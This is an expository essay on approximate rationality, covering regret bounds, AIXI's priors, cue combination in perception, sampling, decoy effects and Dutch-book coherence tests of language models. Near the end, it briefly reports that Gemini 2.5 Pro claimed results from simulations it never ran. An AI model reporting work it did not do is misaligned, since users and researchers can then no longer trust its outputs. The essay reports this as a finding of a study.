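The standard example is Hedge, an algorithm by Freund and Schapire. In each round, every one of *N* strategies suffers a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The learner picks a strategy at random, using probabilities that depend on the strategies' total losses so far. If *L*ᵢ is the total loss of strategy *i*, its probability in the next round is

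$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_j}}$$

The number η sets how fast the learner reacts. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single strategy. If the learner knows that there will be *T* rounds and sets η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*), then, as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports, the expected regret is at most

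$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

With ten strategies, this gives:

| Rounds | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 339 | 0.0034 |

Over 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.14, so each wrong forecast cuts a strategy's weight by about 13% relative to the others. The guarantee doesn't assume that the past resembles the future, and it holds even if an opponent chooses the losses. The limit on regret also grows very slowly with the number of strategies. With a million strategies, the limit for 1,000 rounds rises only from 34 to 83, though the learner has to keep track of them all. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case, but that regret can be much lower in easier cases.

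However, low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best strategy in the comparison class. Suppose the class has two members, "always forecast rain" and "always forecast dry", and rainy and dry days alternate. Each strategy is wrong half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time has zero regret, although anyone who noticed the alternation would never be wrong.

The obvious response is to make the class as large as possible. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a predictor that gives some weight to every computable way of predicting. No program can compute its predictions exactly, and they still depend on the starting weights. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), for any two predictors of this kind there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

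### When the other options' rewards are unknown

Regret compares what a learner got with what it would have got by choosing differently. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, think this is the wrong comparison when the environment can predict the learner. In one of their examples, option A pays 0.50. Option B pays 1 if the learner's program is going to choose A, and 0 if it is going to choose B. The sensible policy is always to choose A and earn 0.50 a round, but its regret is 0.50 a round because B would have paid 1 each time. A program that alternates between the options has a regret of only 0.25 a round, the lowest any program can reach without making random choices, but it earns 0.25 a round, half as much as always choosing A.

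Their own standard uses only the rewards that the agent actually receives. It compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward, and the agent estimates the reward that it will get itself. An agent meets the standard if it satisfies two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
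- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by following its advice, and on those tests the hypothesis's total shortfall must grow without limit.

So the agent can ignore a promising hypothesis only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis doesn't deliver.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known amount *x* between 0 and 1, or bet on a new remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends taking *x* and correctly predicts a reward of *x*, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another always recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 0.5. If nobody can predict the digits, these bets pay at least that much on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least about 0.5. Since the agent's estimates can't stay above what it earns on average,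 it has to earn at least the larger of *x* and 0.5 on average. To do that, it must nearly always bet on the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and take the money when *x* is above 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual one. If *x* is 0.6, a hypothesis that recommends taking it and predicts 0.6 breaks even. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 from the digit loses 0.4 on average each time it wins. It can't bid more than it has, so it soon has to drop out. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that never stops completely, so each one gets more chances later.

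The agent avoids Dutch books only in the limit, and it may bet badly on the digits for a long time before it learns. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a general method. They also argue that no theory can determine in practice what odds we should accept on one particular conjecture. Bounded optimality applies from the first decision rather than only in the limit, but a bounded-optimal program is usually hard to find.

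The standard permits very different behavior even in the limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two agents meeting their standard can end up cooperating almost always or hardly ever.

### An ideal learner with a bad prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, goes further than any of these learners. It starts with some credence in every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute it exactly, so researchers have treated it as an ideal to approximate. Its starting credences, or prior, depend on a choice of programming language, and environments with shorter programs in that language get more credence.

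Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much depends on that choice. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and AIXI is meant to follow some rule of behaviour, which can be any rule that a program can follow. Its prior gives 99% credence to a world that is normal as long as AIXI follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after any departure. The remaining 1% is spread over all computable environments, so the prior still excludes none of them. AIXI then expects a reward of at most 0.01 if it departs from the rule, so it will follow the rule whenever it expects a higher reward from doing so.

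Experience can't correct the mistake. While AIXI follows the rule, the threatening environment and the normal one produce exactly the same observations, so the 99% probability never changes. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the rule gets only one bit in three right, AIXI will keep following it, although random guessing would get half of them right. AIXI is coherent, updates perfectly and learns to predict accurately how much reward its own behaviour will bring, but it never tries anything better.

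One of the paper's corollaries, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", concerns a well-known measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. If AIXI and the measure use different priors, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, for any rule that a program can follow, including "do nothing", some prior brings the rule's score arbitrarily close to AIXI's. So a designer who says that a program scores almost as well as AIXI tells us very little unless she also names the prior.

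Leike and Hutter regard the priors in their proofs as unnatural, and a designer would be unlikely to choose a prior under which the agent believes it risks eternal punishment. But nobody had a satisfactory definition of a natural prior, and one serious attempt to find one had failed. Making AIXI explore more helps, because it can then approach the best reward possible from its current situation, whatever its prior. However, an agent can also meet that standard by entering a trap where every option is equally bad, and exploring may involve actions that it knows are probably disastrous.

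Prediction alone is safer, because changing the prior changes the total number of errors only by a constant. But an agent with a limited life may make fewer predictions than that constant.

### What follows about today

Being rational in the limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for being approximately rational now. Suppose a company proves that its forecasting program is a logical inductor. Customers learn nothing from this about the forecasts they will see, because the proof would still hold if the company replaced the next million days of forecasts with random numbers. Another program might forecast superbly for a million days, which is longer than any customer will live, and then give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 50% forever. That program would not be a logical inductor.

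The company could reply that nobody would insert the random numbers, and that its program constantly corrects its prices to stop traders from profiting. This is a fair reason to study this particular program, and its early forecasts may be good. But the theorem gives no date by which the corrections will have worked, so customers would be relying on the forecasts they had checked.

Hedge's guarantee does justify a claim about the present. After 1,000 rounds with ten strategies, the learner's average loss should be at most 0.034 above the best strategy's. Calling the learner approximately rational assumes that at least one of the ten strategies is good, which depends on the strategies and the weather, not on the algorithm. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the learner could have done very badly in the most recent rounds.

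Measuring a reasoner's current credences is a more direct way to find out whether it is close to coherent today. This is quick for three football results, but for hundreds of logically connected statements it can be as hard as the NP-complete problem that prevents the reasoner from being coherent.

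## The brain: combining sight with touch, and choosing from a menu

Perception poses easier problems than arithmetic, and it provides some of the best evidence that people come close to a standard of rationality. Someone who looks at a matchbox while holding it gets two estimates of its size, one from her eyes and one from her fingers. Both are a little off, by amounts that vary with each attempt. She can get a more accurate estimate than either by averaging them, as long as she gives more weight to the more reliable one.

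### Judging a bar by eye and by hand

Suppose the errors of the two senses are independent, and neither sense tends to guess too high or too low. Write σ with subscript *V* for the typical error by sight and σ with subscript *T* for the typical error by touch (their standard deviations). If sight gets weight *w* and touch gets 1 − *w*, the typical squared error of the average is

$$w^2\sigma_V^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_T^2$$

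This is smallest when each sense's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its squared error, which gives

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2} \qquad \sigma_{\text{both}}^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2}$$

With errors of 1 mm by sight and 2 mm by touch, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined error is 0.89 mm. So touch helps a little, even though its error is twice as large. If the errors follow a bell curve and she has no prior expectation about the size, Bayes' rule gives the same weights.

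In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published a test of whether people combine their senses this way. Four people judged the height of a virtual horizontal bar about 55 mm tall. They saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger at its edges. Because the bar was virtual, Ernst and Banks could make the seen and felt heights differ, and they could make sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

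The researchers first measured each sense alone. Participants felt or saw two bars, one after the other, for a second each, and said which was taller. Using touch, they were right 84% of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5%. Using sight, they reached the same accuracy when the heights differed by about 4% with no scatter and about 20% with the most scatter. From these figures, the formula predicts that the weight on sight will fall from about 0.82 with no scatter to about 0.15 with the most.

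Then the participants used both senses at once, and for one of the two bars the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. Suppose the seen height is 58 mm and the felt height 52 mm, and a participant judges the bar to be as tall as an ordinary one of 56.8 mm. Her weight on sight is then 0.8, because 56.8 is 80% of the way from 52 to 58. The weights that Ernst and Banks measured and the participants' precision with both senses together were close to the predictions. No participant noticed the conflict. The amount of scatter changed unpredictably between trials, so the participants must have set their weights within a second.

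The brain may not need to calculate any variances to do this. If many visual cells each respond most to one height and less to nearby heights, a clear view produces a sharp peak of activity across them and a blurred view produces a broad one. If the brain then multiplies the visual activity for each height by the matching activity from touch, the combined peak falls nearer to the sharper of the two original peaks.

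Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the test from size to shape.

How close these people came to the ideal depends on whether we look at their weights or their errors. For senses with errors of 1 mm and 2 mm, the possibilities include:

| Weight on sight | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 mm |
| 0.7 | 0.92 mm |
| 0.8 (best) | 0.89 mm |
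| 0.9 | 0.92 mm |
| 1.0 | 1.00 mm |

A person who gets the weight wrong by 0.1 loses only 3% in precision, and someone who ignores touch altogether loses 12%. High precision is therefore weak evidence that a person uses the right weights. The more impressive result is that the weights changed as the formula required when the dots scattered.

Shortcuts can also come very close to the optimal estimate in the right conditions. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, describe two that match Bayesian inference under extreme assumptions. Relying on the best clue works well if it is far better than the rest, and counting all clues equally works well if they are about equally good. If sight has an error of 1 mm and touch has an error of 10 mm, ignoring touch makes the estimate only half a percent less precise. If the errors are equal, a plain average matches Bayesian inference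 exactly.

### Should anyone ask whether perception is optimal?

Results like these led some researchers to write that human perception in general is close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, responded by reviewing failures in eight kinds of task. They worked out the best behaviour for each task by assuming, as is usual in the field, that sensory noise follows a bell curve and that participants adopt the probabilities and rewards the experimenter set.

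Rahnev and Denison's list includes many failures to combine senses properly. In one experiment, people who located an object by sight and sound treated sight as more reliable than it was. In another, people who judged texture by sight and touch gave sight too little weight. Several experiments found that two sources were no better than one. Combining can also make judgments worse. Adults who judged a surface's slant from two visual clues could no longer tell what each clue indicated separately, and children, who hadn't yet learned to merge the clues, did better when the clues disagreed. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport such failures because they usually hope to find optimal combination.

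Averages over many people can hide failures too. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. A group's average usually shows little bias in tasks like this, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the participant favoured one answer by more than chance would explain, and participants tended to keep the same bias from day to day.

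Some of the failures reduce people's reward only slightly, though. People who earn a reward for each correct answer usually spend too long on each question. Suppose a participant has a 1.5-second pause between questions, and is right 75% of the time if she answers in half a second and 85% if she takes a full second. Answering quickly earns her 0.375 points a second and answering slowly earns 0.34, about 9% less. In a commentary published with Rahnev and Denison's article, Patrick Simen and Fuat Balcı object to the use of their own experiments as evidence of suboptimality. Their participants earned 97–99% of the maximum possible reward, which they call suboptimal "only in the sense that 3.14 does not equal pi". They concede that people did badly when the clarity of the pictures changed instead of the timing.

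Rahnev and Denison consider "Is this behavior optimal or suboptimal?" a poor question, because the answer depends on assumptions that nobody has fixed. A participant may care about boredom or effort as well as points. She may also bring expectations from everyday life into the laboratory, and it isn't clear whether that should count against her. If we judge her only by how well she uses whatever information and expectations she has, then even a participant who shuts her eyes and guesses counts as optimal.

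They add that for any decision rule, researchers can find prior expectations that make it the best one. For example, someone who leans towards "clockwise" behaves just like an ideal observer who believes clockwise tilts are more common. Strictly, the theorem they cite excludes rules that some other rule would match or beat whatever the stimulus, but researchers can still justify many rules this way.

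Such explanations become useful when researchers test the assumed expectations in other situations. For example, a slowly moving pattern looks even slower when its contrast is low. Bayesian modellers explained this by supposing that the brain expects things to move slowly and relies on that expectation when the view is poor. Later experiments showed that fast patterns can look faster at low contrast, which the explanation doesn't predict. Rahnev and Denison want the field to focus on tests like these and treat whether the decision rule is optimal as irrelevant.

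Claire Chambers and Konrad Kording, two of the Bayesian modellers who replied in the same issue, searched the literature from 1995 to 2018. They found that only about 30% of the articles they analysed claimed optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while about 25% claimed the opposite. They regard Bayesian models mainly as a way to state assumptions openly and as a benchmark.

Alan Stocker gave the strongest defence of optimality. People see a nearly vertical line as more tilted than it is, whereas a simple Bayesian observer would see it as closer to vertical, because vertical lines are common. Stocker and a colleague kept the assumption that people are optimal, but added that the brain has limited capacity and devotes more of it to common orientations. The bias then followed from the best use of that capacity. The model also led them to a general relation between the size of such biases and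 how finely people can tell stimuli apart.

That is a success for the method, but it doesn't show that people are optimal. Rahnev and Denison point out that if a researcher responds to every failure by changing the model until the behaviour counts as optimal, she has assumed optimality. If doubtful assumptions undermine findings of suboptimality, they also undermine findings of optimality that rest on the same assumptions.

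Rahnev and Denison end by proposing a "global optimality scale". Researchers place themselves on it by imagining that they know everything about an organism and asking "what percent of its behavior can be predicted using optimality considerations alone". Rahnev and Denison offer the scale only as a way for researchers to state their philosophical leanings, and they doubt that the question has a correct answer. One problem is that the percentage depends on how behaviours are counted. If a person combines sight and touch perfectly but holds on to a bad investment for ten years, keeping the investment could count as one failure or as many.

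The narrower claim about Ernst and Banks's bar still holds, because it is tied to a specific task, a formula and a measured distance. It doesn't automatically extend to other uses of the senses. Mintao Zhao and William Warren give the example of a walker whose two landmarks point in different directions. If she averages the directions, she will head somewhere in between and get lost. The formula assumes that both sources describe the same thing, and people tend to discount one of two signals when they differ widely.

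### When an approximate answer is as hard as an exact one

Estimating the bar's height is also an easy problem, with one unknown and two readings to combine using a simple formula. Bayesian models of language, diagnosis or explanation involve many unknowns that affect one another, so the number of combinations to consider soon becomes enormous. Modellers usually answer that the brain only approximates the calculation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that even approximation can be intractable for these models in their general form.

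For example, suppose a complicated statement is built from 100 basic facts, and a coin toss decides whether each fact is true. A lamp lights if the tosses make the statement true, or if a separate run of 110 tosses comes up all heads. If you see that the lamp is lit, how confident should you be that the 110 tosses were all heads?

If no combination of facts makes the statement true, the run of heads is the only possible cause, so your credence in it should be 1. If even one combination does, the statement is about a thousand times as likely to be the cause, and your credence in the run of heads should be below 0.001. You could tell these cases apart even with an estimate that was off by 0.4, but doing so would settle whether the statement could be true, which is the same NP-complete problem that makes coherence hard to check. A quick method that always comes within 0.4 of the right credence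 is therefore very unlikely to exist.

Simulation doesn't help, because if you toss the coins repeatedly and keep only the rounds in which the lamp lights, you might wait through 10³⁰ rounds for the first one.

Kwisthout and colleagues argue that adding "approximately" doesn't remove the difficulty unless the modeller also restricts the problems, though they don't deny that the brain may use the kinds of methods the modellers describe. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that the restrictions that make exact calculation manageable are well understood. The influences among the unknowns must not be too tangled, and each unknown must have only a few possible values. Researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation manageable.

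The word "approximates" also needs a definition. Kwisthout (2015) observes that when computer scientists approximate the most probable explanation of some evidence, they usually look for one whose probability is close to the highest. Suppose the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms has probability 0.30 and another has probability 0.29. By that definition the second is an excellent approximation, even though the two may share no illnesses and may call for completely different treatments.

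Anyone who claims that the brain is approximately Bayesian therefore has to say which method it uses, which problems that method covers, and in what sense the results are close to Bayesian ones.

### Five samples of tomorrow's weather

The most popular candidate for the method is sampling, in which the brain imagines a few possible outcomes instead of calculating a probability. Likelier outcomes come to mind more often. Suppose that each time a woman imagines tomorrow's weather, there is an 80% chance she imagines rain. If she imagines it once and goes by that, she will predict rain 80% of the time, although always predicting rain would be best. If she imagines it three times and goes with the majority, she will predict rain 90% of the time, and with five times, 94%.

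This makes errors predictable and gives "approximately coherent" a definite meaning. Suppose the probability in her imagination is 0.6, and she answers "How likely is rain?" by imagining five tomorrows and counting the wet ones. A little later somebody asks "How likely is it to stay dry?" and she imagines five new ones. Her two credences might be 0.8 and 0.6. Over many occasions they average 0.6 and 0.4, but they add up to 1 only about a quarter of the time. If a bookmaker can stake $1 on each ticket, he wins an average of 24 cents from her. With 500 samples for each answer, he would win about 2.5 cents.

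So the number of samples sets her average distance from coherence, and she needs a hundred times as many to get ten times closer. If people in a hurry take only five samples, their method is an approximation, but their answers will often be far off, which is the gap Levy warned about.

More samples don't remove every kind of error. Many sampling methods move through the possibilities in small steps from a starting point, so a person who stops early will give an answer too close to where she began. This resembles the anchoring that Lieder and Griffiths explain by the time each step takes. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* distinguishes noise, which shrinks with more samples, from biases, some of which may remain.

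Sampling supplies the algorithm that Kwisthout and colleagues asked for, but it still needs the restriction. It works for the weather because both outcomes come to mind easily, but it would fail for the lamp.

### A third dish on the menu

Aronowitz uses the example of a restaurant customer to show that even a fully specified model can leave it unclear how rational a person is. The customer thinks a restaurant serves two dishes, Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and she slightly prefers the eggplant. Then she notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which she won't order because she has always found them less tasty than the Xi'an noodles. But now she is drawn to the Xi'an noodles instead of the eggplant.

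Psychologists have found shifts like this in many experiments. They call the third option a decoy, because it is similar to one of the other options but worse, and adding it makes people more likely to choose the similar option. The shift appears to violate a standard called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that a person who prefers A to B when those are the only options must not prefer B to A when there are others.

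Andrew Howes and colleagues argue in *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value* (2016) that such reversals are not evidence of irrationality. In their model, a person has stable values but gets only noisy impressions of what each option is worth and, separately, of which options are better than others. The decoy matters because she can compare the other options with it.

In a simplified version of the diner's case, she is confident that the eggplant is worth 0.55 to her. All she knows about the Xi'an noodles is that they are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so she expects 0.5 and chooses the eggplant. The same is true of the Lanzhou noodles. She then compares the two noodle dishes and feels sure that the Xi'an noodles are better. The better of two such dishes is worth 2/3 on average, so she should now choose the Xi'an noodles. She has learned something about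 her values, which haven't changed.

Her inference depends on her assumption about how dishes get onto menus. If the owner added the Lanzhou noodles because they are worse than the Xi'an noodles, she learns nothing about the Xi'an noodles from the comparison, and they are still worth 0.5 on average. Experimenters choose decoys this way, so a participant who learns from the decoy may be using a habit that works in ordinary restaurants but misleads her in the laboratory.

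The mistake may also do her very little harm. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* points out that in earlier demonstrations the main options were about equally valuable, so it hardly mattered which one people picked. In our example, the diner loses 0.05 if the decoy misleads her.

### Two descriptions of the same diner

The philosopher Thomas Icard explains such choices differently, proposing that a person's credences are her dispositions to produce samples, and that she need not draw those samples from a hidden table of probabilities. He illustrates this with a Galton box, an upright board studded with pegs. Balls dropped in at the top bounce between the pegs and pile up at the bottom in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from that curve, even though the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box.

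Aronowitz applies the idea to preferences in the model that Howes and colleagues built. The mathematics and the diner's choice from every menu stay the same, and only what we call her preferences changes. On what Aronowitz calls the structural account, her preferences are the stable values behind the noise, while on the dispositional account they are her tendencies to favour one dish or another, noise included.

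The relabelling changes which standards she meets:

| | Structural account | Dispositional account |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences ignore irrelevant options | Yes | No |
| She does as well as anyone could with the information she can reach | Yes | No |
| Her choices always reflect her preferences | No | Yes |

An ideal chooser would meet all three. The first "no" in the right-hand column may be too generous, since a tendency isn't a ranking and it may make no sense to test it as one. The second "no" is more tentative. Aronowitz reasons that an observer could, in principle, work out what the diner would choose after endless sampling and give more consistent answers than the diner does.

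To choose between the accounts by how close each brings the diner to the ideal, we would have to decide how much each row of the table matters. We can't just count the rows, two against one, because we could change the count by splitting or merging them. Aronowitz also objects to using closeness as a tie-breaker at all. Psychologists disagree about how rational people are, and a rule that favours whichever model makes people look more rational would prejudge the question.

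Decision theory itself also favours neither account. A Dutch book argument shows that accepting bets that together guarantee a loss is irrational, whatever inner process leads someone to accept them. The theory defines an ideal chooser by what she would choose in each situation, so there is no further fact about whether her preferences lie in her values or her choices. The question arises only for imperfect choosers, because noise makes their choices differ from their values, and "preference" could then refer to either.

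Simplicity helps us choose between the explanations in extreme cases. If the diner ordered almost at random, it would be strange to credit her with a perfect ranking that she could hardly ever use. If she nearly always ordered the same dish, a theory of shifting tendencies would be needlessly complicated. Aronowitz thinks that real people probably fall in between, where neither consideration is decisive.

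### What a brain scan could settle

Suppose neuroscientists found a group of cells in the diner's brain that responded more strongly to eggplant than to Xi'an noodles, whatever else was on the menu. Suppose they also found that the variation in her orders came from other cells, which read this signal imperfectly. That would look very much like a stable ranking behind a barrier. Aronowitz grants that an explicit, well-behaved ranking in the brain would make the dispositional account look too complicated.

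Finding no such cells would be much weaker evidence against the structural account. A ranked list of dishes is only one of countless ways decision theorists could write the same preferences, so we have no reason to expect the brain to store one. The ranking might instead be spread thinly over many cells.

Even the favourable finding depends on the further assumption that those cells hold her preferences. One possible test is to count a brain state as a preference for eggplant if strengthening it makes her order eggplant more often from every menu. The cells might well pass, but a defender of the dispositional account could accept the experiment and reject the test. The defender could argue that if the diner regularly orders noodles when three dishes are on offer, there is no reason to treat a signal she so often overrides as her real preference.

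Aronowitz concludes that neither more decision theory nor more neuroscience will be enough, and that we need additional principles for imperfect agents, perhaps about efficiency, partial coherence or how people learn. This seems right for the diner as described, because the two accounts agree about everything she does. The problem is less worrying for psychologists who only want to predict her order, since they can use the model without the labels.

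The difference matters more to a friend who wants to help her choose. If she has stable values that she can't see clearly, the friend should encourage her to take her time or taste both dishes, because more samples will bring her closer to knowing what she really likes. If her preferences are only her tendencies, more time may give her a steadier answer, but there is no hidden fact about her to uncover.

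We can label the credences of the woman who imagined five tomorrows in the same two ways. If they are the stable probabilities behind her samples, they are 0.6 and 0.4, and her degree of incoherence is zero. If they are the answers she gives, she is usually incoherent, and often badly. The bookmaker wins 24 cents on average under either description, because he trades at the prices she quotes.

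## Language models asked for probabilities

A bookmaker can ignore whatever lies behind the prices he is quoted, so betting tests are convenient for studying language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers disagree about whether these programs have beliefs, but it is easy to ask them for many probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected 365,100 probabilities from 15 models and calculated how much a bookmaker could win.

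### Fourteen questions about one share

Each question was about a company's share return, usually for the next day. The model saw the last 60 daily returns, normally without the company's name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall (more than one standard deviation), a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. The ranges and their combinations give 14 events, such as "a large fall" or "a small fall or a small rise", not counting the certain event and the impossible one. The model answered a question about each event in a separate session. The researchers did this for 100 combinations of a share and a date.

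They scored each set of answers by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee with a total stake of $1, which equals the largest correction the answers need. In one particularly incoherent set, the model gave a small fall 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and "a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167. The bookmaker buys a third of a $1 ticket on each of the first two and sells a third of a ticket on the last. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, so he keeps the difference in price:

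$$\frac{0.8167 - (0.4000 + 0.3833)}{3} = 0.0111$$

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had the lowest average profit, at 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 occasions and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.199. A program that answered 0.5 to everything would average 0.25, because its credences in the four ranges would add to 2.

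The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. This is partly because share prices are so hard to predict that no model had much room to stand out. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the recent figures and always gave the bell curve's probabilities would score about 0.205 on average.

The more coherent models were usually more accurate too, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). Part of this relationship is mathematical, since incoherent answers always contain some avoidable inaccuracy. At an average profit of 0.199, the squared corrections add up to at least 0.04 on average, so the nearest coherent answers would have improved the Brier score by at least 0.0028 per question. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the astrologer's forecasts showed.

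### Coffee, hunches and a second company

Andrews and Sarkar studied what makes GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent and found that one cause was questions that link two things. Adding questions about two companies together, such as "Will A fall sharply and B rise slightly?", raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one company and four about both. In the linked sets, the four questions about both covered every possible return for B combined with a single range for A, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets than for sets without this connection. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.002.

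Incoherence also rose when the person asking made an irrelevant remark, such as mentioning that they had had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, occurred when the person expressed optimism and when they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

The gut feeling is a less clear case than the coffee. Suppose a model would normally give an event 0.4 and its negation 0.6, and the remark moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. However, one user had a hunch that the event would happen and the other that it wouldn't. A coherent forecaster who gave hunches a little weight could answer both users this way, but would have no similar reason to change an answer because of coffee.

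Naming the company or adding a news headline made the answers less coherent, while telling the model how many of the 60 returns fell in each range made them more coherent. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions in one query helped most, reducing the profit almost to what rounding alone would produce.

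### Passing every possible test of the same answers

The simplest test of coherence is whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Failing it proves incoherence, but a pass is only weak evidence of coherence. If the model in the example above had given the three negations probabilities of 0.6000, 0.6167 and 0.1833, every pair would have added up to 1, and the bookmaker would still have made his 1.1 cents. The program that always answers 0.5 also passes all seven negation tests.

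Andrews argues in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers can avoid this problem by using "if and only if" theorems. If nobody can make a Dutch book against the 14 answers, de Finetti's theorem implies that a coherent forecaster could have given them, so no other test of the same 14 numbers could show that they are incoherent. The budget tests for shoppers rest on a theorem of the same form.

This guarantee covers only the answers the researchers have collected. A fifteenth answer could be inconsistent with the first 14 even if those are coherent, just as the football forecaster's mistake appears only when somebody asks about all three results.

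Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had used ten separate checks instead, on forecasts of news events by models of that time. They also measured the guaranteed profit, but with a betting market whose payments depend on the logarithm of the price. For credences *a* in a statement and *b* in its negation, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

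On the logarithmic measure, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation give a profit of 0.010, while credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so they would be equally incoherent on Andrews and Sarkar's measure. The logarithmic measure gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check more than half the time.

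The researchers hoped to find out which forecasters were accurate without waiting for the events. This worked well for a check on conditional probabilities, in which the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts, at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the models that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

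Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by adjusting its answers until they passed a particular check. The forecaster became more consistent on that check, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. This fits how small the guaranteed gain is. Moving from 0.5 and 0.6 to the nearest coherent pair, 0.45 and 0.55, improves the Brier score by only 0.0025 per question. Knowing something about the event could improve the score far more. The correlations probably arise in large part because some models are better at both tasks.

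### Updating on evidence

A model can give coherent answers before and after reading new evidence and still respond badly to that evidence. To test this, researchers need to know how much the evidence should have changed its answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight kinds of protein with made-up names and gave the models the exact probabilities of each experimental result. So the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and Bayes' rule determined the right probability for each protein.

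Five models did poorly when they answered without writing out any reasoning. After several experiments, the probability each gave to the correct protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason in writing before answering, and when they did, they came very close to the right probabilities. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

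In a harder version, no formula gives the answer and the probabilities have to come from simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognized that the problem needed simulation, but reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal. The claim that it approximated Bayesian reasoning here is well supported, because it specifies the task, the method and the measured distance from the right answer. The claim applies only to the model with the ability to run code, since the same model was far off without it.

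Training can also bring a model closer to Bayes' rule, and an ideal reasoner's guesses can be better training material than the correct answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences they must work out over five rounds. One copy of a model had trained on the flights that users preferred, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. The second copy agreed with the ideal assistant on 84% of new recommendations, compared with 69% for the first. This is probably because a user's choice in an early round depends on preferences that the evidence doesn't yet reveal, while the assistant's recommendation reflects what the evidence supports.

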